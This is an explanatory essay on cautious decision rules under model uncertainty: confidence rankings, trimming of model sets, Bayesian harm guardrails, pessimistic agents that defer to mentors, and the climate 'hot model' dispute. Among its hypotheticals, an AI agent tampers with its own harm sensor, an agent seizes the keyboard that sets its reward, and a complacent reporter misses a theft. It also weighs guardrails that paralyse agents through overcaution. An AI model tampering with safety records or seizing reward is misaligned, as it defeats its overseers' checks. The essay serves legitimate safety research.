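Hill's motivating example is an urn of unknown composition. Planning for every possible composition might be reasonable when a billion dollars is at stake, but it looks excessive for a one-dollar bet. The ranges in the table above can serve as a simple confidence ranking. Suppose the agent uses the cutoff of 0.5 for small bets and 0.01 for large ones. After 7 heads in 10, it takes an even-money bet on heads for a dollar, since the lowest bias in the range is 0.52, but refuses the same bet for a million, since the lowest bias in the wider range is 0.24. After 70 heads in 100, the lowest bias in the wider range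 is 0.55, so the agent has enough data to take the million-dollar bet as well.

Hill also argues that the theory separates knowledge from taste. If an agent with one fixed set uses a range of 0.25 to 0.75 for the unknown urn, an observer can't tell whether it knows something about the urn or is willing to take chances. With a confidence ranking, experts can supply the nested sets and policymakers can decide how much confidence each kind of decision requires. This seems better than choosing a cutoff and treating it as a technical detail. But the experts still have to decide which models belong in the outermost set, where contrived models cause the most trouble.

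The ranking must also change as evidence arrives. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes a rule under which the agent first gives up the beliefs it holds with least confidence. Maximum-likelihood updating is a special case of this rule and, according to Kovach, so is partial Bayesian updating.

### An application to hurricane insurance

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) apply the theory to insurers in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*. Insurers buy hurricane forecasts from modelling companies and usually work with a weighted average. One leading company combines 13 models, and a Florida commission used 972 to assess the industry.

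The paper's simplified example has ten models of the chance that a hurricane hits Fort Lauderdale in 2021. In order of their score on past data, they give 0.70%, 0.71%, 0.68%, 0.74%, 0.76%, 0.61%, 0.83%, 0.86%, 0.91% and 0.92%. An insurer is pricing a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane hits, and holding the capital to back it costs $5,000. The weighted average of the models is 0.72%, which gives a minimum price of $5,720. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes double the probability, which raises the price to $6,440.

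Roussos and colleagues instead start from the best model and add the others in order. Low confidence requires only the first model, medium the first five and high the first nine. The insurer judges its stakes moderately high and chooses medium confidence. The highest probability among the first five models is 0.76%, so the minimum price is $5,760. At high confidence it would be $5,910.

The default here is to sell nothing, which is worth the same under every model, so maxmin and unanimity give the same decision. At a price of $5,800, the first six models predict a gain and the last four a loss. If all ten had to agree, the insurer could not sell, although those four have a combined weight of less than 10%. As the theory is meant to ensure, the insurer can sell at medium confidence, where all four are excluded, but not at high confidence, where only the tenth is.

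The ordering of models can determine whether a contrived model prevents a sale. Suppose an eleventh model matches the best one on all past data and predicts with certainty a strike in 2021. If the insurer orders models by score, the eleventh ties for first place and is included by the medium confidence level at the latest. The minimum price then becomes $105,000 for a contract that pays at most $100,000, so nobody would buy it. If the insurer instead orders models by how far their forecasts are from the best model's, the eleventh comes last, outside the nine used even at high confidence. It then can't prevent a sale, but neither could a correct model that predicted an exceptional season. Roussos and colleagues prefer ordering by score when the scores are reliable, and warn that distance need not reflect a model's quality.

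For rare events, scores may not be reliable. Insurers have at most 120 years of usable hurricane records, but British regulators ask them to plan for losses expected once in 200 years. If those 120 years contained one strike on the city, all ten models would have a relative likelihood above 0.95, so the data would barely distinguish them and the ranking would depend mostly on expert judgement. The insurer in the example already uses such judgement to keep the eighth model, which its makers built for another region, from determining decisions.

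### The veto in grave decisions

Under Hill's theory, whether an agent can make high-stakes decisions depends on how wide the largest set is. In the coin example that set was bounded and shrank with data, so the agent could eventually take the large bet. Some climate scientists think that the full range of outcomes from today's models should be taken seriously, but that the real uncertainty is wider. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* concludes that in such cases even the models' full range deserves only low confidence. A high-stakes decision then needs a wider range, in the extreme case from 0 to 1. At that extreme, the unanimity rule blocks almost everything, as it did when the set contained every model the evidence allowed.

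The agent must also know how high the stakes are. Roussos and colleagues measure them, for simplicity, by the worst possible outcome. Any release could end in a burst dam, so by this measure every release requires the largest set, and the tenth model blocks tonight's release if that set includes it. If the controller judges the stakes by the nine ordinary models instead, they look low and the tenth model is left out, even if the dam really is cracked. The theory therefore works best where people can tell in advance which actions could be catastrophic without relying on the disputed models. That is often possible for an insurance contract, where the maximum loss is written down, and probably much harder for an agent in an unfamiliar environment.

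Measuring stakes by the worst outcome limits what the agent can lose on any one decision for which it consults only a small set of models, but losses from many small decisions can add up. An agent that refuses a $1,000 bet on the coin after 7 heads in 10 tosses might still place a thousand separate one-dollar bets on future tosses, all at once. If the true bias is 0.24, the expected loss is $520 either way. To prevent this, a designer would have to measure the stakes of whole plans rather than single actions.

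A dangerous default creates the opposite problem. Suppose the reservoir is flooding, and keeping the gates shut has a value of −500 under all ten models. A release has a value of 0 under nine of them and −1000 under the tenth. Hill's unanimity version attaches stakes to the choice between the two options, so the danger of doing nothing counts towards them. As the flood gets worse, the stakes rise, and a release must be better under more models before the controller can open the gates. Here the controller uses its largest set, and the tenth model blocks the release.

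## Keeping the most probable models in learning agents

Unlike a cutoff on likelihood, a cutoff on posterior weight can separate a good model from a contrived copy of it. A model's *posterior weight* is its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, rescaled so that the weights of all the models add up to 1. If a contrived copy starts with a thousandth of the original's prior probability, it keeps a thousandth of the original's weight as long as their predictions agree. *Trimming* means removing models from the plausible set by a stated rule. Theoretical work on cautious AI agents has used two trimming rules based on posterior weight.

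### Two rules on one list of weights

Cohen and Hutter rank the models by posterior weight and keep them in order, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds a chosen fraction β. They call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) instead keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* also uses this α rule.

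Suppose the reservoir controller has six models with these weights:

| Model | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| F | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With β = 0.9, the running total passes 0.9 at D, so the plausible set is A to D. With α = 0.1, C is the last model whose ratio reaches 0.1, so the set is A to C. Suppose F predicts that the dam will burst if the controller releases water tonight, giving a gain of −1000, while the other models predict a gain of +1. F enters the set and blocks the release if β is at least 0.98 or α is at most 0.02.

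The β rule keeps every model with a weight of at least 1 − β, because the models it drops have a combined weight below 1 − β. The α rule keeps every model with a weight of at least α, because the running total never exceeds 1. If α equals 1 − β, the α rule never keeps a model that the β rule drops, but it can drop many more. With a hundred models of equal weight, β = 0.9 keeps 91 and α = 0.1 keeps ten, and which ten it keeps depends on how the designer breaks ties.

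Requiring unanimity among only the most probable models can be less cautious than averaging over all of them. An agent that averaged all six models would expect a loss of about 19 from the release and would refuse it. The controller with β = 0.9 or α = 0.1 goes ahead with the release because its set no longer includes model F.

### Why the true model stays in the set

The unanimity rule protects the agent only while the true model is in the plausible set. The α rule is attractive mainly because a theorem limits the probability that the true model is ever excluded. Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem for imitation, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* adapts it to predictions of harm. Let δ be the probability of exclusion that the designer will accept. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is in the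 set at every step, however long the agent runs. For example, if the true model has a prior weight of 1/1,000 and the designer accepts a 1% chance of exclusion, the guarantee holds if α is below 1/100,000.

The proof follows the true model's weight, *w*. Let μ(*x*) be the probability that the true model gives to the next observation *x*, and let ξ(*x*) be the weighted average of the probabilities that all the models give to it. By Bayes' rule, observing *x* changes the weight to *w*·μ(*x*)/ξ(*x*), so it changes the reciprocal 1/*w* to (1/*w*)·ξ(*x*)/μ(*x*). The observations really do come from the true model, so *x* occurs with probability μ(*x*). The expected new value of the reciprocal is therefore

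Σ μ(*x*) · (1/*w*) · ξ(*x*)/μ(*x*) = (1/*w*) · Σ ξ(*x*) ≤ 1/*w*,

where the sums run over the observations that the true model considers possible. On average, then, the reciprocal never rises. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *supermartingale*.

The last step of the argument uses Ville's inequality: a supermartingale that is never negative has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* explains this with a share whose price never rises on average. The price has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a hundred times its starting value, because otherwise a buyer could profit on average by selling when it did. Similarly, the true model's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior weight. If it never falls that far, it stays above α, and the α rule keeps every model above α. The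 same argument works for the β rule with 1 − β in place of α.

This guarantee is stronger than a likelihood cutoff's because the 1% covers all the checks together. A cutoff's error rate covers only a single check, so checking after every observation creates many more chances to exclude the true model. The theorem also allows an environment that changes over time or responds to the agent.

No better bound holds in general. Suppose the true model gives a particular first observation a probability of 1%, another model gives it 100%, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If the true model has a small prior weight, there is a 1% chance that it loses about 99% of that weight at the first step, and later data never restore it.

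The guarantee requires a large set. With α at 1/100,000 and half of the weight on the top model, the set can contain up to about 50,000 models, and any one of them can stop the agent from acting. The designer also has to guess the true model's prior weight to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance on how to do that. If the true environment isn't among the models, its prior weight is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

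### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies the α rule to its guardrail for an AI system's actions. The paper introduces the idea with a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the others may outvote the member who has the correct theory. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of the risk, it can't underestimate the true risk. Actual theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail uses only those that pass the α rule.

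The guardrail rejects an action if any model in the set gives a probability of harm above a threshold *C*. This is the unanimity rule with the gain defined as *C* minus the predicted probability of harm. When the true model is in the set, the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true probability. So if α is small enough for the theorem to apply, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never permits an action whose true probability of harm is above *C*.

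This bound applies to each action separately. If *C* is 0.1 and an agent takes 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, it has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. To keep the total risk below 10%, *C* would have to be about 0.004.

The guardrail may also help against an agent that tampers with its own safety records. Suppose one model counts actual harm, and an otherwise identical model counts whatever harm a sensor records. While the sensor works, the data can't distinguish the two, so a small enough α is very likely to keep both. If the first model also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, that model is enough to block the first attempt. If an attempt does succeed, the guardrail may not block later ones, because the false records count as evidence for the second model.

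### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these guardrails on a simulated slot machine, or *bandit*, with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that the agent can see, each either on or off. An arm's average reward is the number of its "on" features that appear on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a model, and all are equally likely at the start. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

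An episode ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every arm. The experimenters ran 10,000 episodes with several values of α and *C*, and compared the α rule with three other ways of estimating the probability of an explosion.

| Estimate that the guardrail uses | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Highest in the set, α close to 0 | Rejected almost every action, so few deaths and little reward |
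| Highest in the set, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Highest in the set, α close to 1 | Rarely rejected an action, so frequent deaths, with more reward up to a point |
| Average over all models by posterior weight | No deaths at low *C*, frequent deaths at higher *C* |
| Estimate of the one model with the highest product of weight and probability of harm | About as conservative as α close to 0 |
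| Estimate of the true model, which a real agent wouldn't know | Almost no deaths at low *C*, many at *C* = 0.1 |

With α close to 1 and *C* = 0.1, explosions happened early enough to reduce the reward as well. In a separate test where the agent chose arms at random, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. This is unsurprising because at α = 1 the set contains only the top-ranked model.

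This experiment contains no contrived models, so the paralysis at low α comes from the agent's ordinary ignorance. Before the first pull, a very small α keeps all 1,024 lists. About five arms in six have at least four features on. For each of these arms, there is a list under which all those features produce reward, and the arm then has a nearly even chance of causing an explosion. The guardrail can therefore reject most arms before the agent has learned anything.

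With 1,024 equally likely models and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem applies only when α is below about 0.00005. The guardrail was usable only at larger values, where it did about as well as a plain average. So in this environment, the guarantee seems to have applied only to an agent that hardly acted.

### Overcaution

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists overcaution first among its open problems. Some simple theories might fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. Any one such theory in the set could veto a harmless action, and the paper gives no bound on how much this would hamper the agent. The theorem ensures that the set contains the true model, but it doesn't ensure that the set excludes contrived ones.

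More data can even bring a contrived model into the set. In the earlier example, the true model has a prior weight of 1/1,000 and α is just under 1/100,000. Suppose a contrived copy of the true model starts with 1/10,000 of its weight, or 1/10,000,000, which would normally be too little to enter the set. The copy makes the same successful predictions as the true model, so its weight rises in proportion. Once the true model has more than about 10% of the total weight, the copy has more than 1/100,000 and enters the set. It stays there until someone tries the action that it predicts will end in disaster.

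### Letting a mentor act

The paper's suggested remedy is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. The veto applies only to the agent, so the mentor can still take the disputed action. If the mentor opens gate 3 and the dam holds, every model that assigned probability 1 to a burst permanently loses all its weight. Models in this design predict from past actions, observations and rewards, with no record of who chose each action, so a contrived model can't easily keep its weight by predicting a burst only when the agent opens the gate. However, if the dam really is cracked, the mentor will burst it by opening the gate.

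At each step the agent finds the plan with the best worst-case value over its set of models. It also samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their posterior weights, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. The agent defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own plan's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own plan's worst-case value is zero.

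Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results assume that the agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. Roughly, an agent that kept falling short of the mentor would keep deferring and seeing what the mentor's actions lead to. Models that predicted these outcomes badly would lose their weight. The remaining models would estimate the value of the mentor's policy almost correctly, and the agent could then do at least as well by following it.

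The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. The reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

However, these results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up or how often it asks for help before then. In a forum post introducing the design, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism known to be safe. A high β matters for safety because their theorem about avoiding unprecedented events relies on it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that such an agent might end up always deferring. His comment is compatible with the proof, because the probability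 of deferring can go to zero eventually but stay high for longer than anyone will run the agent.

Having the mentor act alone for an initial demonstration period could help, because the designer can then treat the resulting posterior weights as the new prior. If the true model's weight rises from 1/1,000 to 1/2, α could rise from 1/100,000 to 1/200 with the same 1% chance of failure. Cohen and colleagues point out that this works well when many of the wrong models make early mistakes, but slowly when each of them differs from the true model at only one late step.

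### How many questions an imitator asks

Cohen and colleagues give some numbers for an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. Its models are guesses about what the demonstrator would do. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in its set gives to the demonstrator taking it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator to choose. A single model can still block an action by giving it a probability of zero, but the result is a question to the demonstrator instead of inaction.

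In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the demonstrator answers yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹², or about 531,000, possible models. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that whoever is making the recommendations has these probabilities wrong. At step 1,000 of one run, the probability of a particular recommendation ranged from 11% to 44% across the models in the set, so the imitator made it with the lowest of these probabilities, 11%.

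With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps across 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation at only about three in eight steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of requests. This is encouraging, although the models were simple and included the true one, and the clients' tastes never changed.

The paper also proves a finite but very loose bound on the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. With equal prior weights in the toy example, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over 32,768 steps could never exceed 32,768. The bound depends on 1/α³, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether it can be improved.

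### Later work on mentors and guardrails

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a finite-time result for a different kind of agent. It also criticises the earlier performance guarantee for comparing the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached. An agent that has already caused a disaster passes this test if the mentor could do no better from that state.

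Their own measure is *regret*, which is how much more total reward the mentor would collect than the agent from the same starting point. The agent compares its situation with earlier ones and asks for help when the situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues prove that both regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The bound on regret can grow only slightly more slowly, however. If situations vary along ten dimensions, it grows as the number of steps to the power 0.95.

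This result assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations, instead of using a prior over models. In the reservoir example, an agent relying on this assumption would in effect dismiss the contrived model, since tonight looks like many earlier nights. It would also dismiss a real crack with no visible sign.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) returns to averaging. It discusses Scientist AI, a proposed system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) based that system on a Bayesian posterior over theories. The guardrail in the 2026 paper uses the system's single estimate of the probability of harm, *p*, which approximates the average over all theories. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),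 by at least a set amount compared with giving no answer.

Under such a rule, a model's influence depends on its weight. Suppose model F gives a release a 100% chance of bursting the dam, and the chance of a burst is otherwise 0.1% whether or not the controller acts. With a weight of 2%, F raises the log-odds of a burst by about 3.1, which may be enough to block the release. With a weight of 1/100,000, it raises them by only 0.01. A guardrail that used the highest estimate in its set would still let F block the release by itself, if α were low enough to keep F in the set. But Bengio and colleagues no longer have a guarantee about the true model. Their safety result concerns the risk estimated from the posterior, and they leave open whether the data are good enough for that estimate to reflect the real hazards.

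## Whether trimming removes the models that warn of catastrophe

Nobody has data on the effects of an action that nobody has taken. A model that predicts a new kind of catastrophe may therefore have little support, and a rule that trims poorly supported models may remove it. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent will probably avoid the actions such models predict to be catastrophic if it trims little enough. However, the models the proof relies on have the same form as contrived ones, so an agent protected this way will also avoid some actions for superstitious reasons.

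### A theorem about unprecedented events

For Cohen and Hutter, an *event* is any condition that a program can check from the agent's history and the action just chosen. "The controller opens gate 3" is an event. So is "everyone is probably about to be dead", an example from the forum post on Cohen and Hutter's design. Their agent keeps its most probable models until their combined weight exceeds β, and then follows the plan with the best worst case. The theorem states that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause a given event is at most

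(1 − β) / (*c* · *w*).

Here *w* is the prior weight of the true model, and *c* is the prior weight of a second model, the *protecting model*, divided by *w*. As β approaches 1, the bound falls to zero. The mentor may still cause the event, but if the mentor can be trusted not to, the event will probably never happen. The designers need only a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the catastrophe they fear, not a definition of it.

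The protecting model copies the true model until the event happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so this is the worst possible future. The proof has four steps.

1. The protecting model is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter assume that these include the true environment and every other model computable within the same limits on time and memory. The protecting model needs only the true model's program and a check for the event, so it qualifies if the check is cheap enough.
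2. Until the event happens, the two models make identical predictions. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor, and the protecting model always has *c* times the true model's weight.
3. By the supermartingale argument in the previous section, the true model's weight has at most a probability δ of ever falling to δ*w*. If it never does, the protecting model's weight stays above δ*cw*. The β rule cannot drop a model with a weight of at least 1 − β, so the protecting model stays in the set if 1 − β is at most δ*cw*.
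4. While the protecting model is in the set, any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. If another plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor.

The theorem covers only actions that cause the event immediately. Cohen points out that "taking an action that will probably cause the event later" is itself an event, but recognising it may take more computation than the assumptions allow, so the guarantee is weaker for disasters that happen long after the action.

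### The protecting model is a contrived model

The protecting model can prevent the event even if it is wrong about everything that follows. Suppose the event is that the agent seizes the keyboard on which an operator types its reward. The true model may correctly predict very high reward afterwards, but the protecting model falsely predicts zero, and that prediction stops the agent. The theorem's guarantee can therefore cover harms to people that the agent's reward does not reflect.

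But the protecting model is also contrived, because no data support its prediction of disaster. The proof does not depend on the event being bad. If the event is "the controller opens gate 3", its protecting model is the contrived model that blocked gate 3 in earlier sections.

The same failure probability also covers many events at once. As long as the true model's weight stays above δ*w*, every protecting model with a ratio of *c* or more stays in the set. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is never the first to do anything that a short enough program can recognise, whether it is a massacre or a cure. Cohen and Hutter accurately sum up their results as "pessimists respect precedent". A commenter on the forum post called this an odd sort of conservative that "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance".

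This theorem would no longer hold if a trimming rule removed every contrived model. The true model could still block actions whose harms show up in its expected utility, such as a burst from a real crack, and that protection is much easier to secure, as the arithmetic shows.

### What the guarantee costs in bits

The size of *c* depends on the prior. A common prior in this literature gives each model a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of a program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the check for an event adds 20 bits to the true model's program, *c* is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

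Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.1, perhaps after a long demonstration by the mentor, and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most

0.01 × 2⁻²⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 10⁻⁹.

The agent must be 99.9999999% pessimistic. If only the true model had to stay in the set, with the same 1% chance of failure, 1 − β could be as large as 0.001.

A superstition that takes 25 bits to add to the true model starts with a weight of 0.1 × 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹. This is above 10⁻⁹, so the superstition is in the set from the first step. More complex superstitions enter the set as the true model gains weight. The table repeats the calculation for other events, still with *w* = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure.

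| Bits needed to recognise the event | Largest permitted 1 − β | Superstitions certain to be in the set at the start | Once the true model has nearly all the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10⁻⁶ | up to 16 bits | up to 19 bits |
| 20 | 10⁻⁹ | up to 26 bits | up to 29 bits |
| 50 | 10⁻¹⁸ | up to 56 bits | up to 59 bits |
| 100 | 10⁻³³ | up to 106 bits | up to 109 bits |

The gap of about ten bits comes from the factor of 1,000 in 1/(δ*w*). A designer can narrow it by accepting a higher chance of failure or by starting with more weight on the true model. With *w* = 0.5 and a 10% chance of failure, the gap is about four bits. It can't shrink below zero, because any superstition simpler than the check for the catastrophe has more weight than the protecting model. This looks like a serious problem in practice, because a program that recognises "everyone is probably about to be dead"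 from an agent's raw observations is probably very long, while "the agent takes action 3 at a step divisible by seven" takes very few bits.

Cohen suspects that the keyboard example needs a much lower β than the theorem requires. In that example, the warning comes from a model in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, and that model may be quite probable in its own right. So the agent may behave well in some important cases even when its pessimism is too low for the theorem's guarantee to apply, but the argument for this is informal.

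*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a later design that relies on the same kind of model without trimming. Its agent averages over all its models and yields to a mentor when even its best plan has an average value of −1 or less. The agent can't rule out that an event that has never happened will bring the lowest possible reward, −*L*, from then on. If *L* is large enough, that possibility alone makes it yield.

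Under averaging, a warning counts for less the more complex it is. Suppose a plan is otherwise worth 1 and the true model has nearly all the weight. If *L* is about two million, a 20-bit warning lowers the average to −1, while a 25-bit superstition lowers it only to 0.94. It would take 32 such superstitions about the same plan to match the warning's effect. Under the β rule in the earlier example, the warning and a single superstition have equal power to block the plan.

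### Ferries on Tuesdays

Cohen takes up the problem of superstition in a later forum post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*. The post describes a more practical version of the agent, trained against an adversary. The adversary looks for a world-model under which the agent gets low reward, but the model's loss on the observed data can't be much higher than that of the best model. If the loss includes a penalty for complexity, this limit works much like a cutoff on posterior weight. Raising the limit on loss makes the agent more pessimistic.

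If the adversary can find a plausible story in which every action ends badly, the agent can't act. Cohen's example of a silly story is that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. An agent that has never seen a Tuesday crossing has no data against that story. Cohen suggests supplying data about safe actions, making bad models more complex, and being pessimistic only about chosen questions. Cohen also argues that inaction is a mild way to fail.

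The first suggestion comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In the standard example, a system guards a diamond, and people train a "reporter" to say whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter says what the system actually knows. Another says what a person watching the video would believe, so it misses a theft if the thief fools the camera. Both can match the training data. Cohen would consult many reporters and raise the alarm if any of them reports a theft.

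Suppose the complacent reporter takes 100 bits to specify and the honest one takes 110. The agent needs at least 10 bits of leeway to include the honest one. That leeway also admits a 108-bit version of the complacent reporter, which adds an 8-bit superstition that the diamond disappears on Tuesdays. If the designer finds a training method that raises the complacent reporter to 112 bits, the honest reporter becomes the simplest. A leeway of 3 bits then keeps both reporters and excludes the versions with the Tuesday superstition, which take 118 and 120 bits.

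This is a good remedy when the true model contains the warning. It doesn't help with the theorem on unprecedented events, because there the protecting model is the truth plus a check. However complex the designer makes the complacent models, the protecting model still takes 20 more bits to describe than the truth, and so does the truth plus any 20-bit superstition.

Cohen's second suggestion, *selective pessimism*, is to plan for the worst on some questions and use ordinary expected values on the rest. A designer with a dataset of truths and lies could make the agent pessimistic about "Am I telling a lie right now?" but risk-neutral about God and ferries. If every lie in the training data receives the lowest return, the data fit a model in which all lies do, including those too subtle for people to detect. The agent then avoids those lies too, even if only detectable lies are punished in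 its most probable model.

Selective pessimism removes the ferry problem and seems the most promising of the suggestions for systems with a few well-understood dangers. But it covers only the questions on the designer's list, while the theorem was attractive because it covered disasters nobody had thought to define. It also leaves superstitions about the listed questions in place. A reservoir controller that is pessimistic only about burst dams would still have to take into account a model in which a god bursts dams on Tuesdays.

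Finally, Cohen argues that an overly pessimistic agent would fail gracefully rather than catastrophically. That is true where the default is safe, as refusing to act is for many AI systems, but not for the flooding reservoir. The designers of a useless agent are also under pressure to lower β until it does something, and they would first lose the protection that needs 1 − β to be 10⁻⁹.

### Trimming by fit, by complexity and by prediction

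A designer can remove a model because it predicted the past badly, because it is complicated, or because of what it predicts about the action under consideration.

As shown earlier, trimming models by how well they fit past data can't separate a contrived model from the good model it copies, but it also keeps models that correctly warn about untested actions.

Trimming by prior complexity does separate true warnings from superstitions, but a model's length is an imperfect guide to its truth. Suppose a port authority raises a chain across the harbour every Tuesday, and a ferry that hits it will sink. A model that includes the chain may take as many bits as the model with the angry god, or more. A cutoff on complexity then keeps the superstition whenever it keeps the warning. In return, the designer gets the guarantee from the previous section that the chance of ever dropping the true model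 is at most δ, whatever that model predicts, provided the designer has not overestimated its prior weight.

Trimming by prediction means removing the models whose forecasts are extreme. The designer might calculate the gain from tonight's release under all ten models, discard the lowest as an outlier, and require the other nine to agree. This rule removes the tenth model whether the dam is sound or cracked. The worse the disaster a model predicts, the more certain the rule is to discard it, and it does so just when the agent is considering the action that the model predicts would cause the disaster. If the true model is the only one that predicts a disaster, the rule drops it every time, so no small δ can bound the chance of losing the true model.

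People often decide that a model is unreliable because its forecast is extreme, then look for faults in its record that they would have overlooked in a model with a moderate forecast. A designer can guard against this by settling how to test the models' fit to past data before seeing what they predict about the decision.

### The dispute over "hot" climate models

Climate scientists faced this choice when modelling centres released CMIP6, the latest shared collection of climate models. *Equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was above 5°C in 18% of these models. A 2020 review of evidence from historical temperatures, the distant past and physical processes gave a 90% range of 2.2 to 4.9°C. The Australian research centre CLEX (2021) noted that the high-sensitivity models included some from respected centres and "can't be rejected out of hand".

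*Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, recommends weighting models by how well they reproduce other evidence. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), by the same scientists, explains the method. The recommended screen uses the *transient climate response*, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. It keeps models with a response between 1.4 and 2.2°C and discards the other 40%.

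This screen combines trimming by fit with trimming by prediction. The case for it was that the hottest models had reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age had trouble with that too. But the screen excludes models based only on how much warming they predict, so it would discard a hot model that matched the record well.

The limits of 1.4 and 2.2°C are also a 66% range, which leaves about one chance in three that the true value lies outside. That is acceptable for the group's main purpose of stopping a cluster of hot models from distorting averages, but it would be a poor basis for a unanimity rule. The group warned against throwing the hot models away because it put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%. It recommended using them to study unlikely but severe outcomes, which is what an agent is doing when it consults a set of models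 so that any warning can block an action.

Later work has reopened the question of which models fit. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb, 2025) compared models with satellite data on the planet's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and radiates, and found that models with low sensitivity failed to reproduce the trend since 2001. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) then argued that natural variability had biased the earlier temperature tests. The bias was strongest from 1981 to 2014, the period that previous papers had used, according to *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026). Correcting for this bias and adding the satellite data gave a transient response of 1.9 to 2.6°C.

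Other studies still find that the hottest models fit poorly. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) updated the older temperature test with data up to 2024 and got 1.28 to 2.33°C, only slightly higher than before. In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) found that models with an equilibrium sensitivity of 3 to 5°C best matched the size of the energy imbalance. Outside scientists quoted by Aris mostly welcomed the new method, though one was not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good test. Gyuleva wants confirmation from other evidence.

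The disagreement would change decisions. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build homes on low ground. The default is not to build, and building has a positive gain only if the transient response is below 2.4°C.

| Plausible set | Transient response | Unanimity rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All CMIP6 models | 1.3 to 3.0°C | blocks |
| 2022 screen | 1.4 to 2.2°C | permits |
| Boardman and colleagues | 1.28 to 2.33°C | permits |
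| Gyuleva and colleagues | 1.9 to 2.6°C | blocks |

If Gyuleva and colleagues are right, the 2022 screen removed models that should have had a veto and kept some that should not. Even if Boardman and colleagues are right, a few unusual decades can skew a test of past fit, because every model is tested against the same record and the errors don't average out. The result also depends on which part of the record the test uses. In Bimpiri and colleagues' comparison, 13 of 30 models matched the size of the energy imbalance since 2001, but only 10 matched its trend.

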